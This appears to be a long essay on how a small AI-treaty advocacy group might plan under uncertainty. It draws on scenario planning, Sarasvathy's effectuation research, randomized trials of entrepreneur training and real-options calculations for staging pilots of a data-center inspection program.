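| Superintelligence is not possible before 2035 | Governments negotiate for years, with public support | Smaller agreements have to come first |

A tested inspection method would help in both accident scenarios, and probably in the slow scenario without an accident. A five-year campaign to change public opinion would help only if superintelligence is far off. A ready draft would be valuable after an early accident, but MIRI's researchers have already written one, so the group's engineers can probably add more than its lawyers.

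A plan made this way has several steps that depend on what happens. The group might push for a full treaty if an accident happens, and for a small agreement on inspections if nothing has happened by the end of 2027. The table also shows which forecast to ask for. An estimate of the chance of an alarming accident before 2029 would affect the plan more than another estimate of the chance of a treaty.

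The same test works across different ideas of what would make AI safe. Convergence Analysis discusses two alternatives to a ban: a single well-controlled AI system or agency that keeps the peace, and faster development of defensive technology. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compare nine such visions in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable in almost all of them, but a larger American lead over China looks less valuable in those that try to preserve a balance of power. The treaty group could therefore work on security without first deciding whether a treaty is the best hope. However, widely shared goals also tend to attract other funders, so the group's own contribution may be small.

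Scenarios can persuade people just by being vivid. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose in *Dark Speculation* that one team invent detailed catastrophes and a separate team estimate their probabilities and costs. Their model is a US government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from an imagined bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta. The exercise specifies the street corner and the wind direction. The think tank CFG did something a little like this when it asked independent experts for feedback on its AI scenarios. In the treaty group, the two China specialists could write an account of how the talks collapsed in 2028, and colleagues who didn't help write it could estimate how likely it was.

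### Playing to one's outs

In the accident example, nearly all of the treaty's chance comes from worlds where an accident happens. Even if the chance of an accident were only 10%, those worlds would account for 99% of the treaty's chance. This suggests that the group should prepare mainly for an accident, however unlikely it thinks one is.

In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player who is far behind will usually lose by playing cautiously, so they work out which cards could still win the game and play as if one of them were coming. Players call this playing to your outs. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) recommended this attitude to people who think humanity will probably lose control of AI. Ladish was replying to Yudkowsky, who had suggested that they aim to "die with dignity", by which he meant improving humanity's odds of survival while staying honest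 about how bad they are. Ladish thought the two strategies were identical, but found the phrase "die with dignity" demotivating.

Yudkowsky had also warned against assuming that something convenient and improbable is true just because the plan would fail otherwise. People who do this usually do it more than once. The group might assume that Beijing will accept foreign inspectors, then that Congress will ratify quickly, then that no other country will defect. If each assumption has a 20% chance given the ones before it, there is a 0.8% chance that all three are true, and the group's work may be useless if any of them is false.

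Ladish answers by distinguishing unlikely assumptions that are comfortable to make from things that have to work in any successful plan. It makes sense to work on one of these necessary parts even if the rest of the plan will probably not be ready in time. Inspections come fairly close to counting as necessary, because almost any enforceable ban needs them, but Beijing's acceptance of a particular kind of inspector does not count.

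Readers of Ladish's essay objected that a Magic player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways the world could avoid an AI catastrophe. Things may simply be less bad than they look, and a desperate plan can ruin that chance. If the group decided that only an accident could help and began publicly attacking every official who favored smaller steps, it might lose the people it would need if progress turned out to be slow. Another reader expected a hundred people playing to their own outs to get in each other's way. Ladish accepted some of this but worried more about people who make no plans.

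Playing to outs therefore seems a good way to choose among projects that do little harm if the hoped-for event never comes, such as the inspection work. It is a bad reason to take a gamble that would do damage in the more likely scenarios.

### Working forwards from twelve people

Sarasvathy drew five principles from how expert entrepreneurs reasoned aloud about a business problem. She does not claim that following them makes a particular business succeed. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the treaty group.

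| Principle | What an entrepreneur does | What the group could do |
|---|---|---|
| Bird in hand | Starts from who they are, what they know and whom they know | Lists its engineers' skills and its director's friend in the Canadian foreign ministry |
| Affordable loss | Commits no more than they can bear to lose | Gives three people two months to try something |
| Crazy quilt | Works with anyone who commits something real | Takes up an offer of a building, and stops chasing people who only express support |
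| Lemonade | Makes use of surprises, including bad ones | Offers its help to officials whom a failed summit has left without a plan |
| Pilot in the plane | Treats the future as something people make | Asks what its partners could bring about together |

The first row leaves out money because Sarasvathy argues that thinking about money or time draws attention to what people lack, while they can use their knowledge and contacts repeatedly without running out.

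The principles form a cycle. On what Sarasvathy calls Day 1, the group looks at its means and thinks of things it could do with them. It might notice that its engineers could run a mock inspection of a data center. It decides what it can afford to lose, which here is two months' work by three people. (This limit covers only the group's own loss, and a badly designed treaty could cost people who never agreed to the risk.)

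On Day 2 the group starts talking to people. The director mentions the idea to the friend in Ottawa, who offers to send an observer. The owner of a small data center lends it to the group for a weekend, and a university lends some sensors. After the trial, the group has a tested method, a site and an interested government, none of which it had before.

The partners' commitments also change the goal. The Canadian official wants to know what happens inside Canada's data centers and has no opinion on superintelligence, so the next goal becomes a Canadian inspection program. The data center's owner insists on protecting customers' names, which rules out some methods. Sarasvathy describes this as two cycles that run together, one adding resources and the other narrowing the choices, until something definite takes shape. Surprises affect both cycles. For example, when the US government suspended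 foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, a group like this could have asked which Canadian ministers had just become interested in international rules.

The group never had to estimate the chance of a treaty. It had something to do in the first week, and it would have lost two months if the Canadians had lost interest.

### Can control replace prediction?

Sarasvathy says expert entrepreneurs learn that they don't need to predict the future to the extent that they can work with things already in their control. Her example is an umbrella, which makes a weather forecast unnecessary. This is a stronger claim than that forecasts are often unreliable, and it differs from the usual view that people can control the future to the extent that they can predict it.

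She treats prediction and control as separate scales, which gives four ways to act. Causal planners predict well but control little, while visionaries rely on both prediction and control. Adaptive planners rely on neither and react quickly, and effectual planners rely on control alone.

An umbrella works because it is cheap, the owner controls it, and it protects the owner whatever anybody else does. The group has a few options with similar advantages. For example, once it has tested an inspection method, it can offer the method to governments in 2027 or in 2031, so it has less need to predict when they will become interested. But Sarasvathy's approach relies on partners who choose to join, and the two governments that matter most may never do so.

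People who rely on control also need to know what they are protecting against. They carry umbrellas because they know that it sometimes rains and that rain falls from above. Sarasvathy accepts that knowledge of the past and present is useful, and adds that an umbrella can also be a walking stick or a weapon. That flexibility helps an entrepreneur who would be happy to sell walking sticks, but it helps the group much less.

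Experts can misjudge how predictable a situation is, so Sarasvathy says they decide in advance which mistake they would rather make. When in doubt, they treat the future as unpredictable, much as a court presumes innocence. One entrepreneur told her that trusting a bad prediction is expensive, while someone who wrongly treats the future as uncertain soon finds out. That is plausible in a market, where customers respond within weeks, but a treaty campaign that ignored an accurate forecast of superintelligence by 2028 might find out too late. Presuming unpredictability therefore makes more sense for questions such as which government will help first than for how soon superintelligence might arrive.

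### When the final goal can't change

Effectual entrepreneurs let their goals change, which is the main difficulty in applying their method to AI safety. Sarasvathy (2024), in *Lean Hypotheses and Effectual Commitments*, describes how Paul Graham's first company, Artix, tried to put art galleries online, but the galleries didn't want to be online. Graham and his partners realized that much the same software could run online shops, so they started Viaweb. Most merchants weren't interested yet either, but Viaweb was ready when they became interested. Graham could succeed even though the galleries stayed offline. But if the policy group found that governments didn't want a ban, and its engineers started a profitable data-center security company instead, the group would still have failed.

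The group could still keep its final goal and let its intermediate goals change, and Sarasvathy's work gives this some support. In the same article she writes that an action is effectual because it relies less on prediction, and that whether it starts from means or from a goal is secondary. In her book she adds, following the economist Herbert Simon, that means and ends form hierarchies, so a goal achieved today can become a means tomorrow. She also writes that expert entrepreneurs tend to express their values as things they will not do. The group could treat the ban this way by taking any useful opportunity that doesn't make a ban less likely.

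But somebody has to judge which opportunities those are. Graham could see whether shops were paying for Viaweb. The group can see whether Canada adopts inspections, but not whether this makes a ban more likely. It might make governments more willing to ban AI development by showing that inspections work, or less willing by making them comfortable with development that inspectors have approved. Planning toward a fixed final goal therefore still requires some of the prediction that effectuation was supposed to avoid.

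To decide on the Canadian offer, the group still has to predict whether the effect would be good or bad and whether it would be large enough to be worth two months, but this is much easier than estimating the probability of a treaty to within a fraction of a percentage point. The list of conditions helps with that judgment. The Canadian program would help with inspections, the third condition, and might later help with the fifth by bringing in another country. The group should refuse an offer that helps with none of the five, on this route or another, even if the partner is generous. The reply to the objection therefore holds only for a group that also plans backwards.

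One advantage of effectuation still doesn't apply to the group. Sarasvathy says effectuation raises the chance that an entrepreneur willing to start several ventures will eventually succeed, without directly changing any one venture's chance of success. The group can try several governments and several kinds of inspection, but these attempts all serve a single treaty, and the group can't move on to a different one if the world runs out of time.

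A fixed goal can also be the wrong goal. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI recounted that its founders started it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the problem of making such an AI safe. If MIRI had treated speeding up AI as its final goal, it would have kept doing something it had come to think was dangerous.

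The twelve people should therefore probably regard preventing a catastrophe as their final goal and the treaty as a very important intermediate one. But a broader goal makes it easier to justify almost anything. An engineer who leaves the group for a better-paid job at an AI company can say, perhaps sincerely, that they are still working to prevent a catastrophe.

### How drift would show

Drift is hard to notice because each step can be reasonable. Suppose every time the group changes its intermediate goal, the new work is worth 80% as much to the treaty as the old work. After five changes, the work is worth about 33% as much as the original work, even though no single decision looked like giving up.

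The reason for each change is the best evidence of whether the group is learning or drifting. MIRI changed direction because its co-founder decided that an assumption was false. If the group moves from inspections to general AI training for civil servants because it found that civil servants are blocking inspections, it is learning. If it moves because a ministry offered to pay for the training, it is probably drifting, even if someone later thinks of a connection with the treaty. The group should write down its reason before accepting the money, since it will be easy to find a better-sounding one afterwards.

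The definition of success may also loosen. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, November 2026) reported that the two presidents had agreed to this principle for major military decisions, but that neither side had explained how it would work. The agreement is a mildly encouraging sign that the governments are willing to agree on something, but it doesn't advance inspections or ban anything. If the group's annual report presented it as a step towards "international AI governance" and no longer mentioned a ban, a funder should ask when the goal changed.

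Funders can also look at how staff spend their time. If nine of the twelve worked on one of the five conditions in the first year and only three do in the third, the group has changed its purpose, whatever purpose its website lists. Funders can also check what the group has stopped saying in public. Staff may drop the call for a ban to avoid upsetting a partner that pays for a conference, even if the partner never asks them to.

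The group can still change its first plan, as Graham did when he stopped calling art galleries. If the China specialists have made no progress in two years and see no prospect of any, the group can move them to work on the pact with warning signs, or on persuading a third country, without drifting.

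## What studies of entrepreneurs show

The advice to work forwards from present means comes from research on people who start companies. There is fairly good evidence that many successful founders think this way, but much weaker evidence that it helped them succeed.

### How expert founders reason

Sarasvathy, in *Effectual Reasoning in Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, studied people who had clearly succeeded. She invited 245 founders, 45 accepted, and she analyzed recordings of 27. All of them had stayed for more than ten years with a company they founded and had taken it public. She asked them to think aloud while making ten decisions about turning an imaginary product, a game about entrepreneurship called Venturing, into a business. Thinking aloud has an advantage over ordinary interviews, because people who explain a decision long afterwards can make up a good story about it.

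Over 63% of the 27 founders, or about 17, reasoned effectually more than 75% of the time. *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making* (Dew, Read and colleagues, 2009) compared the founders with 37 MBA students who worked on the same problems. Most of the students had been managers, but 87% had never started a company.

| | 27 expert founders | 37 MBA students |
|---|---|---|
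| Did not believe the market research they received | 15 people | 2 people |
| Mentioned costs or the money available | 24 people, 108 times | 16 people, 27 times |
| Mentioned working with partners | 55% of people, 21 times | 10% of people, 5 times |
| Discussed the business as a whole, beyond the question asked | 21 people, 123 times | 4 people, 5 times |
| Mentioned gut feeling, intuition or personal opinion | 9 times | 6 times |

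The founders' distrust of market research is striking, even though another count in the same paper gives 14 founders and 3 students. One founder would have tried to sell the product before making it, and called this kind of market research "hands on actual selling". But the founders rarely mentioned their instincts, and weren't simply trusting them.

The founders talked more than the students, which inflates their counts. This can't easily explain the whole difference, because the founders brought up money more than five times as often per person. The measure of customer choice is more doubtful. The students chose to sell to more kinds of customers, which Dew and colleagues took as a sign that they were chasing the highest expected return, but the students could also have been spreading risk.

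The cause of these differences is less clear. The founders were on average 27 years older than the students. Dew and colleagues suspect that MBA courses had taught the students to rely on predictions, in which case the students may have been the unusual group. In 2018, members of the same team compared expert founders with expert managers and again found differences, so age and inexperience are probably not the whole explanation.

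The treaty group should also notice that the founders doubted figures about demand for a product that did not exist yet. The founders might have taken a forecast of new regulations, or of progress in AI, more seriously.

### The founders nobody interviewed

The bigger problem is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from successes without looking at failures. Sarasvathy found her founders on a venture capitalist's list of the hundred most successful entrepreneurs from 1960 to 1985 and a list of national winners of an Entrepreneur of the Year award. Neither list included people who had reasoned the same way and gone bankrupt.

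Studying only successful founders can be misleading. Suppose 10,000 people start companies. Of these, 8,000 reason effectually, and 1% of them take a company public. The other 2,000 plan causally, and 2% of them take a company public. A researcher who interviewed every founder of a public company would meet 80 effectual founders and 40 causal ones. Two-thirds of the founders interviewed would be effectual, even though effectuation had halved their chance of going public.

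Dew and colleagues follow a tradition of research on experts that began with chess masters. Researchers can learn how chess masters think without interviewing bad players. A master has beaten strong opponents hundreds of times, so luck is a poor explanation for the master's record. Luck could more easily explain the founders' success, because they had started about seven companies each and had to take only one public to qualify for the study. If every company had a 1% chance of going public by luck, about 7% of people who started seven would qualify.

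Affordable loss might also be common among these founders because people who risk everything on their first company can rarely start a seventh. That would fit Sarasvathy's claim that effectuation helps people who are willing to try repeatedly, but it would not show that limiting losses made any one company more likely to succeed.

### Do effectual founders do better?

Other researchers have tested whether companies with more effectual founders perform better. *A meta-analytic review of effectuation and venture performance* (Read, Song and Smit, 2009) combined results from *Journal of Business Venturing* articles covering 9,897 new ventures and found that three of the principles were associated with better performance. *The effectiveness of effectuation* (Chen, Liu and Chen, 2021), another meta-analysis, also found a generally positive relationship, which was stronger in older firms, high-tech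 industries and emerging countries.

The main problem is that the founders chose their own methods, which even a large sample of nearly ten thousand ventures doesn't solve. A company that is doing well attracts partners, so partnerships may be a result of success as well as a cause. Failed companies are also harder to survey. The stronger relationship in older firms fits slightly poorly with a theory about how to begin when nobody knows what the market will be. It is what one would expect if success made effectual habits easier to practice.

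*Prediction and control under uncertainty* (Wiltbank et al., 2009) studied 121 angel investors and their 1,038 investments. Angel investors put their own money into new companies, so their position is closer to a philanthropic funder's than an entrepreneur's is. Investors who emphasized control had fewer failures than the others but no fewer successes, while those who emphasized prediction made larger investments. This is encouraging for a funder who wants to lose less money on long shots. However, the investors who emphasized control may also have known their industries better or spent more time helping the companies, and either could have prevented failures.

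The evidence for formal planning is mixed as well. Among the studies that Sarasvathy reviews, Delmar and Shane (2003) found that founders with business plans were less likely to give up and developed their products faster, while Honig and Karlsson (2004) found no strong relationship between plans and performance. Smolka and colleagues (2016) found that causal and effectual planning were each associated with better performance, and that founders who used both did better still. This somewhat supports the treaty group's decision to plan in both directions, though the founders who used both may simply have been more capable.

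Effectuation's best-known critics, Arend, Sarooghi and Burkemper, argued in *Effectuation as Ineffectual?* (2015) that its supporters had tested it too little, had not made clear when it should work, and had neglected matters such as competition. Sarasvathy and other researchers replied the following year. They objected that the critics had treated effectuation as a theory that should predict which companies do better, when it describes a process by which founders and their partners create something none of them had planned. This is a reasonable defense of effectuation as a description, but anyone deciding whether to recommend it to a campaign still needs the kind of evidence the critics asked for.

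### Teaching founders to test their ideas

A randomized trial can provide such evidence. Researchers randomly choose which founders learn a method, so the more talented founders can't all choose the same method. The researchers also track all the participants, including those who quit.

The largest trials of this kind taught a method that competes with effectuation, which its developers call the scientific approach. A founder writes down a theory of why the business should work, derives hypotheses that could prove false, tests them, and changes the plan if they fail. One founder in London, who sold consumer electronics, believed that customers know little about technology and only want their problem solved. To test this theory, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and others simply as memory cards. The cards advertised for particular devices sold much better,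 and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making*, by Gambardella, Camuffo and Cordova, describes the first trial, which took place in Milan with 116 start-ups. The start-ups were split into two groups that each attended ten training sessions, and the researchers collected data at 16 points over about a year. Both groups learned the same tools, such as customer interviews and surveys, but only one learned to use them to test a theory. The trial therefore measured what the scientific approach adds to ordinary business training.

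*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) reports three more trials and analyzes all four together, covering 759 firms. The table compares founders who learned the scientific approach with those who received ordinary training.

| Trial | Firms | Difference in share who stopped | Difference in average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points | +€10,799 |
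| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | +€3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points | +€6,999 |

The effect on stopping is the most convincing result. About a third of all the founders abandoned their project during the study, so a difference of 9.8 percentage points is large. In a direct comparison of two groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big in fewer than 1 in 200 trials. The trained founders also stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier on average.

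The effect on revenue is much less certain. Most of the firms were very young and many earned nothing, while one earned almost €1.5 million. That firm alone would raise its group's average by about €3,900. Camuffo and colleagues group the firms by instructor and calculate that a difference of €6,999 would arise only 3% of the time if the training had no effect. A simple comparison of the two averages, using the spread of revenues they report, gives roughly 25%.

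The researchers also counted "radical pivots", major changes in what a firm offers or to whom. The first trial had suggested that trained founders pivot more often, but the larger sample showed no clear difference in the average number of pivots. Trained founders were 8.3 percentage points more likely to pivot exactly once and 3.7 percentage points less likely to pivot more than twice.

Camuffo and colleagues explain this with a simple rule. A founder estimates how likely the current idea is to succeed and commits to it if the estimate is above some threshold. Otherwise, the founder pivots if the next idea seems likely to clear the threshold, and stops if not. A founder with a theory can rank ideas in advance and try the best ones early, and so has less reason to keep pivoting after the first few fail. Having a theory also makes founders more aware of how they could be wrong, which raises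 the threshold and leads more of them to stop. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers developed it to fit the results and haven't tested it directly.

Another reason for caution is that the instructors knew which method they were teaching. The training also raised founders' scores for working scientifically by only about 0.3 on a 0-to-5 scale, a small change in habits to account for so many more decisions to stop. Camuffo and colleagues describe all four trials as preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans in advance. But the public registry's entry for the first trial, *A Scientific Approach to Decision-Making* (2020), appeared almost four years after that trial ended, so readers can't use it to check which outcomes the researchers originally planned to measure.

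These trials also couldn't measure what the abandoned projects would have earned, so it is hard to tell how many of the decisions to stop were good. Camuffo and colleagues regard stopping as a benefit because it saves founders from wasting years on a bad idea. That is probably right on average, since most new companies fail.

The approach may also suit some founders better than others. *Making business model decisions like scientists* (Novelli and Spina, 2024) reports an experiment in which training helped entrepreneurs who already had a well-developed business model. Those without one began to question the basis of their business, became more uncertain, and did worse in the short term. The experiment had 261 participants, the same number as the London trial, so it is probably not independent evidence.

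### A trial of both methods

None of these trials taught effectuation, but *Essays on predictive and non-predictive strategies* (Messinese, 2022) reports one that did. The trial randomly assigned 308 Italian start-ups to three groups of roughly equal size. All three received eight online sessions between October 2020 and February 2021, and about 70% of the material was the same for every group. In the rest, one group learned the scientific approach, another learned effectuation, and the third was free to use its own judgment.

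The scientific group learned to decide what would count as a failed test before seeing the result. One of its members wanted to build an online marketplace for small, sustainable Italian fashion brands. She interviewed brands, ran surveys and advertising tests, and gave up the idea after finding that young customers rarely searched for sustainable clothes and trusted the existing shops more than she had expected, and that many brands already had their own websites.

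The effectual group learned to set an affordable loss and look for early commitments. One member, who wanted to sell made-to-measure swimwear, decided how much time and money she could lose. She persuaded her aunt, a dressmaker, to sew the first pieces and an influencer to join the business. Potential customers criticized the idea harshly and she failed to sell the collection, but she could still afford to continue, so she launched the company. It was still running when Messinese wrote about it.

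The averages are consistent with these two stories. Effectual founders were 9.2 percentage points less likely to stop than scientific founders, and stopped about five weeks later. Effectual founders earned about the same as founders who had learned neither method, while scientific founders earned about €3,500 more than either group.

This is the most direct evidence on the treaty group's choice of method, but it is weak. With about a hundred founders in each group, a 9.2-point gap in the share who stopped would arise by chance roughly one time in seven. Messinese reports a much smaller probability, but calculates it by grouping founders by instructor, which can make a result look more certain than it is when there are only four instructors. Average revenue was under €3,000, and most firms earned nothing. The trial also took place during the pandemic, which made it harder to meet the partners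 that effectual founders depend on.

The founders may have stopped less often partly because their trainers encouraged them to keep exploring ideas after bad news if they could bear the loss. A course that taught affordable loss as a strict limit might have led some founders to stop earlier. Messinese's two advisers, Gambardella and Camuffo, had helped develop the scientific approach, so a trial designed by supporters of effectuation would be useful.

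Messinese suggests that effectual founders might do better in the long run, because turning a bad idea into a good one takes time. They might, but the trial followed them for only about a year.

### Sarasvathy's objection to testing

Sarasvathy agrees with supporters of hypothesis testing that traditional business plans work badly, but disagrees about what to do instead. A founder who tests whether customers want a product assumes the answer already exists. Sarasvathy thinks the answer often depends on what the founder and committed partners do next, since the market may not exist until they create it.

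Sarasvathy's example is Paul Graham's move from art galleries to online shops. Graham had read in the press that everyone wanted to sell online, which was false at the time. Sarasvathy points out that a careful test would have rejected his hypothesis, but Graham went ahead without one and succeeded.

A test in 1995 could have missed the demand that Graham's success depended on, because it would have measured what merchants wanted then, not what they would want later. His success shows that ignoring a negative result can work, but not how often it does. Other founders must have built products that customers didn't want, and then run out of money because the customers never changed their minds.

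Her other, stronger reply to the trials is that effectuation leads to cheaper failures and more innovative successes. If so, revenue after one year is the wrong measure. A fairer trial would record how much each founder had lost by the time they stopped, and whether those who failed went on to start something else. An effectual founder who stops five weeks later but has spent half as much money may have made the better decision.

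### What a treaty campaign can use

The people in these studies were running a business or imagining one. A treaty campaign differs from a business in three ways, each of which affects what it can learn from founders. It has nothing to sell, hears little from the governments it is trying to persuade, and can't replace its goal with a more promising one.

A campaign's lack of sales matters most when applying the principle of affordable loss. A start-up without customers usually runs out of money, but donors may fund a campaign for years while governments ignore it. If the treaty group ran ten projects the size of its mock inspection and all of them failed, it would have used up five years of one person's work, even though each project was affordable. The group therefore needs a limit on its total losses as well as on each project.

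Poor feedback matters most for hypothesis testing. The electronics seller could see within weeks which memory cards sold, but an official who praises the group's work may be sincere or just polite. The next table assumes that an approach to a government has a 5% chance of working and shows how much a single test should change that estimate. A test that is "right 80% of the time" gives a good result for 80% of the approaches that would work and a bad result for 80% of those that wouldn't.

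| Quality of the test | Chance after a good result | Chance after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 17% | 1.3% |
| Right 60% of the time | 7% | 3.4% |

Three independent bad results from the weaker test would lower the chance about as much as one from the better test. A campaign that copied the trained founders and stopped after one discouraging meeting would often be reacting to noise.

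The group can combine the two methods well by asking for commitments, which give it better evidence. Suppose it believes that governments avoid AI inspections because they fear that inspectors would learn commercial secrets. It writes down a prediction that at least four of ten ministries will assign an engineer to repeat its demonstration, then shows officials from all ten a method that protects those secrets. A ministry that assigns an engineer gives up some of that engineer's time, so the assignment is better evidence than praise. If four ministries do so, the theory has passed a test and the group has four partners. If none does, something other than secrecy is probably holding them back.

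The group should learn from the ministries that decline to join, by asking them why, as well as from those that join. Otherwise it would repeat the mistake of interviewing only successful founders. The group should also study earlier treaty campaigns that failed, since the people who write about their campaigns are mostly those who won.

A founder who abandons a fashion marketplace can start a different business, so they lose little by setting a high threshold for continuing. The treaty group has a single final goal, so it can be nearly as strict about any one route to a treaty, but not about the treaty itself. Changing course once or twice rather than repeatedly, as the trained founders did, seems sensible here too. But if its plans are still vague, the group should expect some discomfort, since founders with vague plans became less certain and did worse at first. A funder who judged the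 group after six months might mistake these early difficulties for failure.

Graham's merchants illustrate the risk of abandoning a route too completely. A ministry that declines because it has no engineer to spare may accept if the group lends it one. If voters' lack of interest in AI is the reason, the ministry might accept after an accident, so the group could stop meeting with it but keep the inspection method ready and stay in touch with one official.

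## Committing in stages: real-options reasoning

If the treaty group keeps its inspection method ready for a ministry that has said no, it pays a little every year to hold a real option, which it will use only if the ministry changes its mind. "Real" distinguishes it from a financial option, which is a right to buy or sell an asset, such as a share, at a fixed price. Real-options theory provides a way to work out what a real option is worth, and therefore how much of a project to pay for now.

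### From valleys to factories

The idea comes partly from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) studies choices that nobody can undo. Suppose a government can build on a valley this year or wait. If it waits, it can still build next year, when it may know more about what the valley is worth. If it builds now, it can't reverse the decision.

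Cost-benefit analysts used to compare the expected benefits of building and preserving as if the government would learn nothing in the meantime. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits to having done this too. The comparison leaves out

**option value = expected value of choosing after learning − expected value of the best choice fixed in advance**

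This value can't be negative, because a planner can always ignore what they learn, but it can be zero. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that a planner gains nothing by delaying if their ignorance can't be resolved.

The finance scholar Stewart Myers coined the term "real options" in 1977, according to *Real Options Analysis*, and economists such as Dixit and Pindyck developed the theory for companies. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) imagines a firm that can build a factory for $800 and make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300, so a firm following the usual rule of investing whenever expected returns exceed the cost would build. But waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, is worth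 $386.

Fisher argued that this option value is equivalent to the one in the valley example. Mensink and Requate (2003) disagreed, because Pindyck's figure also includes the effect of delay itself, which would exist even if the firm learned nothing. In the widget example, learning the price is worth about $114 and the year's delay costs about $27. An AI safety organization should also estimate the value of learning and the harm from delay separately, because delay nearly always does some harm, but the organization learns from waiting only if useful information arrives in the meantime.

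In *Falling Forward* (1999), the management scholar Rita McGrath applied the theory to new ventures and criticized researchers for treating entrepreneurial failure as simply bad. She argued that founders can do well by pursuing very uncertain outcomes if they invest only when conditions are favorable, which keeps their failures cheap.

### A pilot and a full program

Suppose the treaty group wants to train inspectors from many countries to check data centers. There is a 20% chance that governments would use the program, which would then be worth 40. A pilot in one data center costs 1 and the full program costs 10. (If one unit is $200,000, the full program costs $2 million, the same as the grant in the earlier examples.) A funder who commits to both at once can expect

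**20% × 40 − 11 = −3**

Now suppose the funder pays for the pilot first, and the pilot reveals for certain whether governments would use the program. Four times out of five, the funder loses 1 and stops. One time in five, the funder pays another 10 and gets 40:

**−1 + 20% × (40 − 10) = +5**

The odds and prices are the same as before. The improvement of 8 comes entirely from the 80% chance of saving the 10 that the full program would have wasted.

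Real pilots are less reliable. Suppose this one gives a good result for 80% of programs that would succeed, but also for 30% of those that would fail, perhaps because some ministries take part out of politeness. Out of 100 such programs, 20 would succeed, and 16 of these get a good result. Of the 80 that would fail, 24 get a good result. A program with a good result therefore has a 16 in 40 chance of success, or 40%, and building it is worth 40% × 40 − 10 = 6. Since 40% of pilots give a good result, the plan is worth

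**−1 + 40% × 6 = +1.4**

After a bad result, the chance of success is only about 7%, so the funder should stop. If nearly half of the failing programs got a good result, the pilot would not be worth its cost. Companies have similar trouble interpreting their results. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* describes the lack of a visible market price for their projects as an important challenge, and managers can end up expanding bad projects or dropping good ones.

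In the plan above, the funder builds the full program only after a good result (the option to expand) and otherwise stops (the option to abandon). The table adds one more piece of flexibility at a time to the +1.4 plan.

| Option | Example | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Expand, or abandon after the pilot | The plan above | +1.4 |
| Abandon later as well | The funder pays for the full program in two halves, and the first half shows whether it will succeed | +2.6 |
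| Switch | After a bad pilot, the group uses its sensors for another project, worth 1 | +2.0 |
| Wait | Before the pilot, the funder waits for free news that exposes half of the programs that would fail | +3.0 |

Flexibility often costs extra. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow's *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* gives the example of a power plant that can burn several fuels, which makes sense only if the ability to switch is worth more than the added construction cost. By the same reasoning, the treaty group should pay at most 0.6 more for sensors it could also use in the other project.

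### Expected value with later choices included

This is consistent with expected-value planning. Paying 11 whatever happens has an expected value of −3, while paying 1 and then deciding whether to pay the rest has an expected value of +1.4. A planner who compares only "fund everything" with "fund nothing" misses the best plan, which is to fund the first stage and then decide.

Real-options reasoning therefore needs probabilities too, and for an AI treaty most of them will be guesses. The funder can at least check how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision. If everything else in the example stays the same, the pilot is the best choice when the program's chance of success is between about 15% and 46%. Above 46%, the funder should skip the pilot and build the program. Below 15%, the pilot costs more than it is worth. Below about 11%, the pilot could not change the decision, because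 even a good result would not justify the full program.

With a perfect pilot, the lower limit drops from 15% to about 3%. A group that has little idea of its odds may therefore gain more from improving its pilot than from commissioning another forecast.

Options reasoning also favors long shots. Suppose success is half as likely but worth twice as much, giving the program a 10% chance of being worth 80. Committing to everything at once is still worth −3, but with a perfect pilot the staged plan rises from +5 to +6, because success is worth more and most failures still cost only 1. This is the sound reasoning behind McGrath's advice to founders. But applicants can easily use it to make a weak project look attractive, by describing a success so large that even a tiny chance of it would justify a pilot.

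Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that real-options theory suits risk, but that under Knightian uncertainty people struggle to estimate the quantities it requires. McGrath and colleagues reply that a firm facing ordinary risk could use conventional methods, and that options appeal partly because they help with judgment when the risks are unknown. They are right that a planner doesn't need a formula to see the sense in a cheap test. But without at least rough numbers, the planner can't tell a pilot worth +1.4 from one that wastes 1.

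Few companies seem to use the formal models. Lambrecht's *Real options in finance* says practitioners have been slow to adopt them, although surveys suggest managers' decisions are close to what the theory recommends. Sakhartov's *Real options theory* (2026) says only a few of the theory's predictions follow from verbal reasoning and most require formal models. For a $2 million grant, a page of arithmetic like the one above is probably enough, since a more elaborate model would use the same guesses.

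### When the opportunity may close

So far the funder could take as long as they liked. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the opportunity closes during the pilot, perhaps because governments choose another method or somebody builds superintelligence first. The funder still pays for the pilot but can use a good result only 70% of the time:

**−1 + 70% × 40% × 6 = +0.68**

If the chance of closing is above about 58%, the pilot is not worth running. The chance could realistically be that high for a year-long pilot starting in December 2026 if Lifland and colleagues are right about how soon AI will outperform top experts.

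A faster pilot might still be worthwhile. If the opportunity has a 50% chance of closing within a year, and the risk is steady, it has about a 16% chance of closing within three months. The year-long pilot is then worth 0.2, while an equally accurate three-month pilot is worth about 1.0. The faster pilot would be as valuable as the slow one even if it gave good results for 42% of failing programs instead of 30%.

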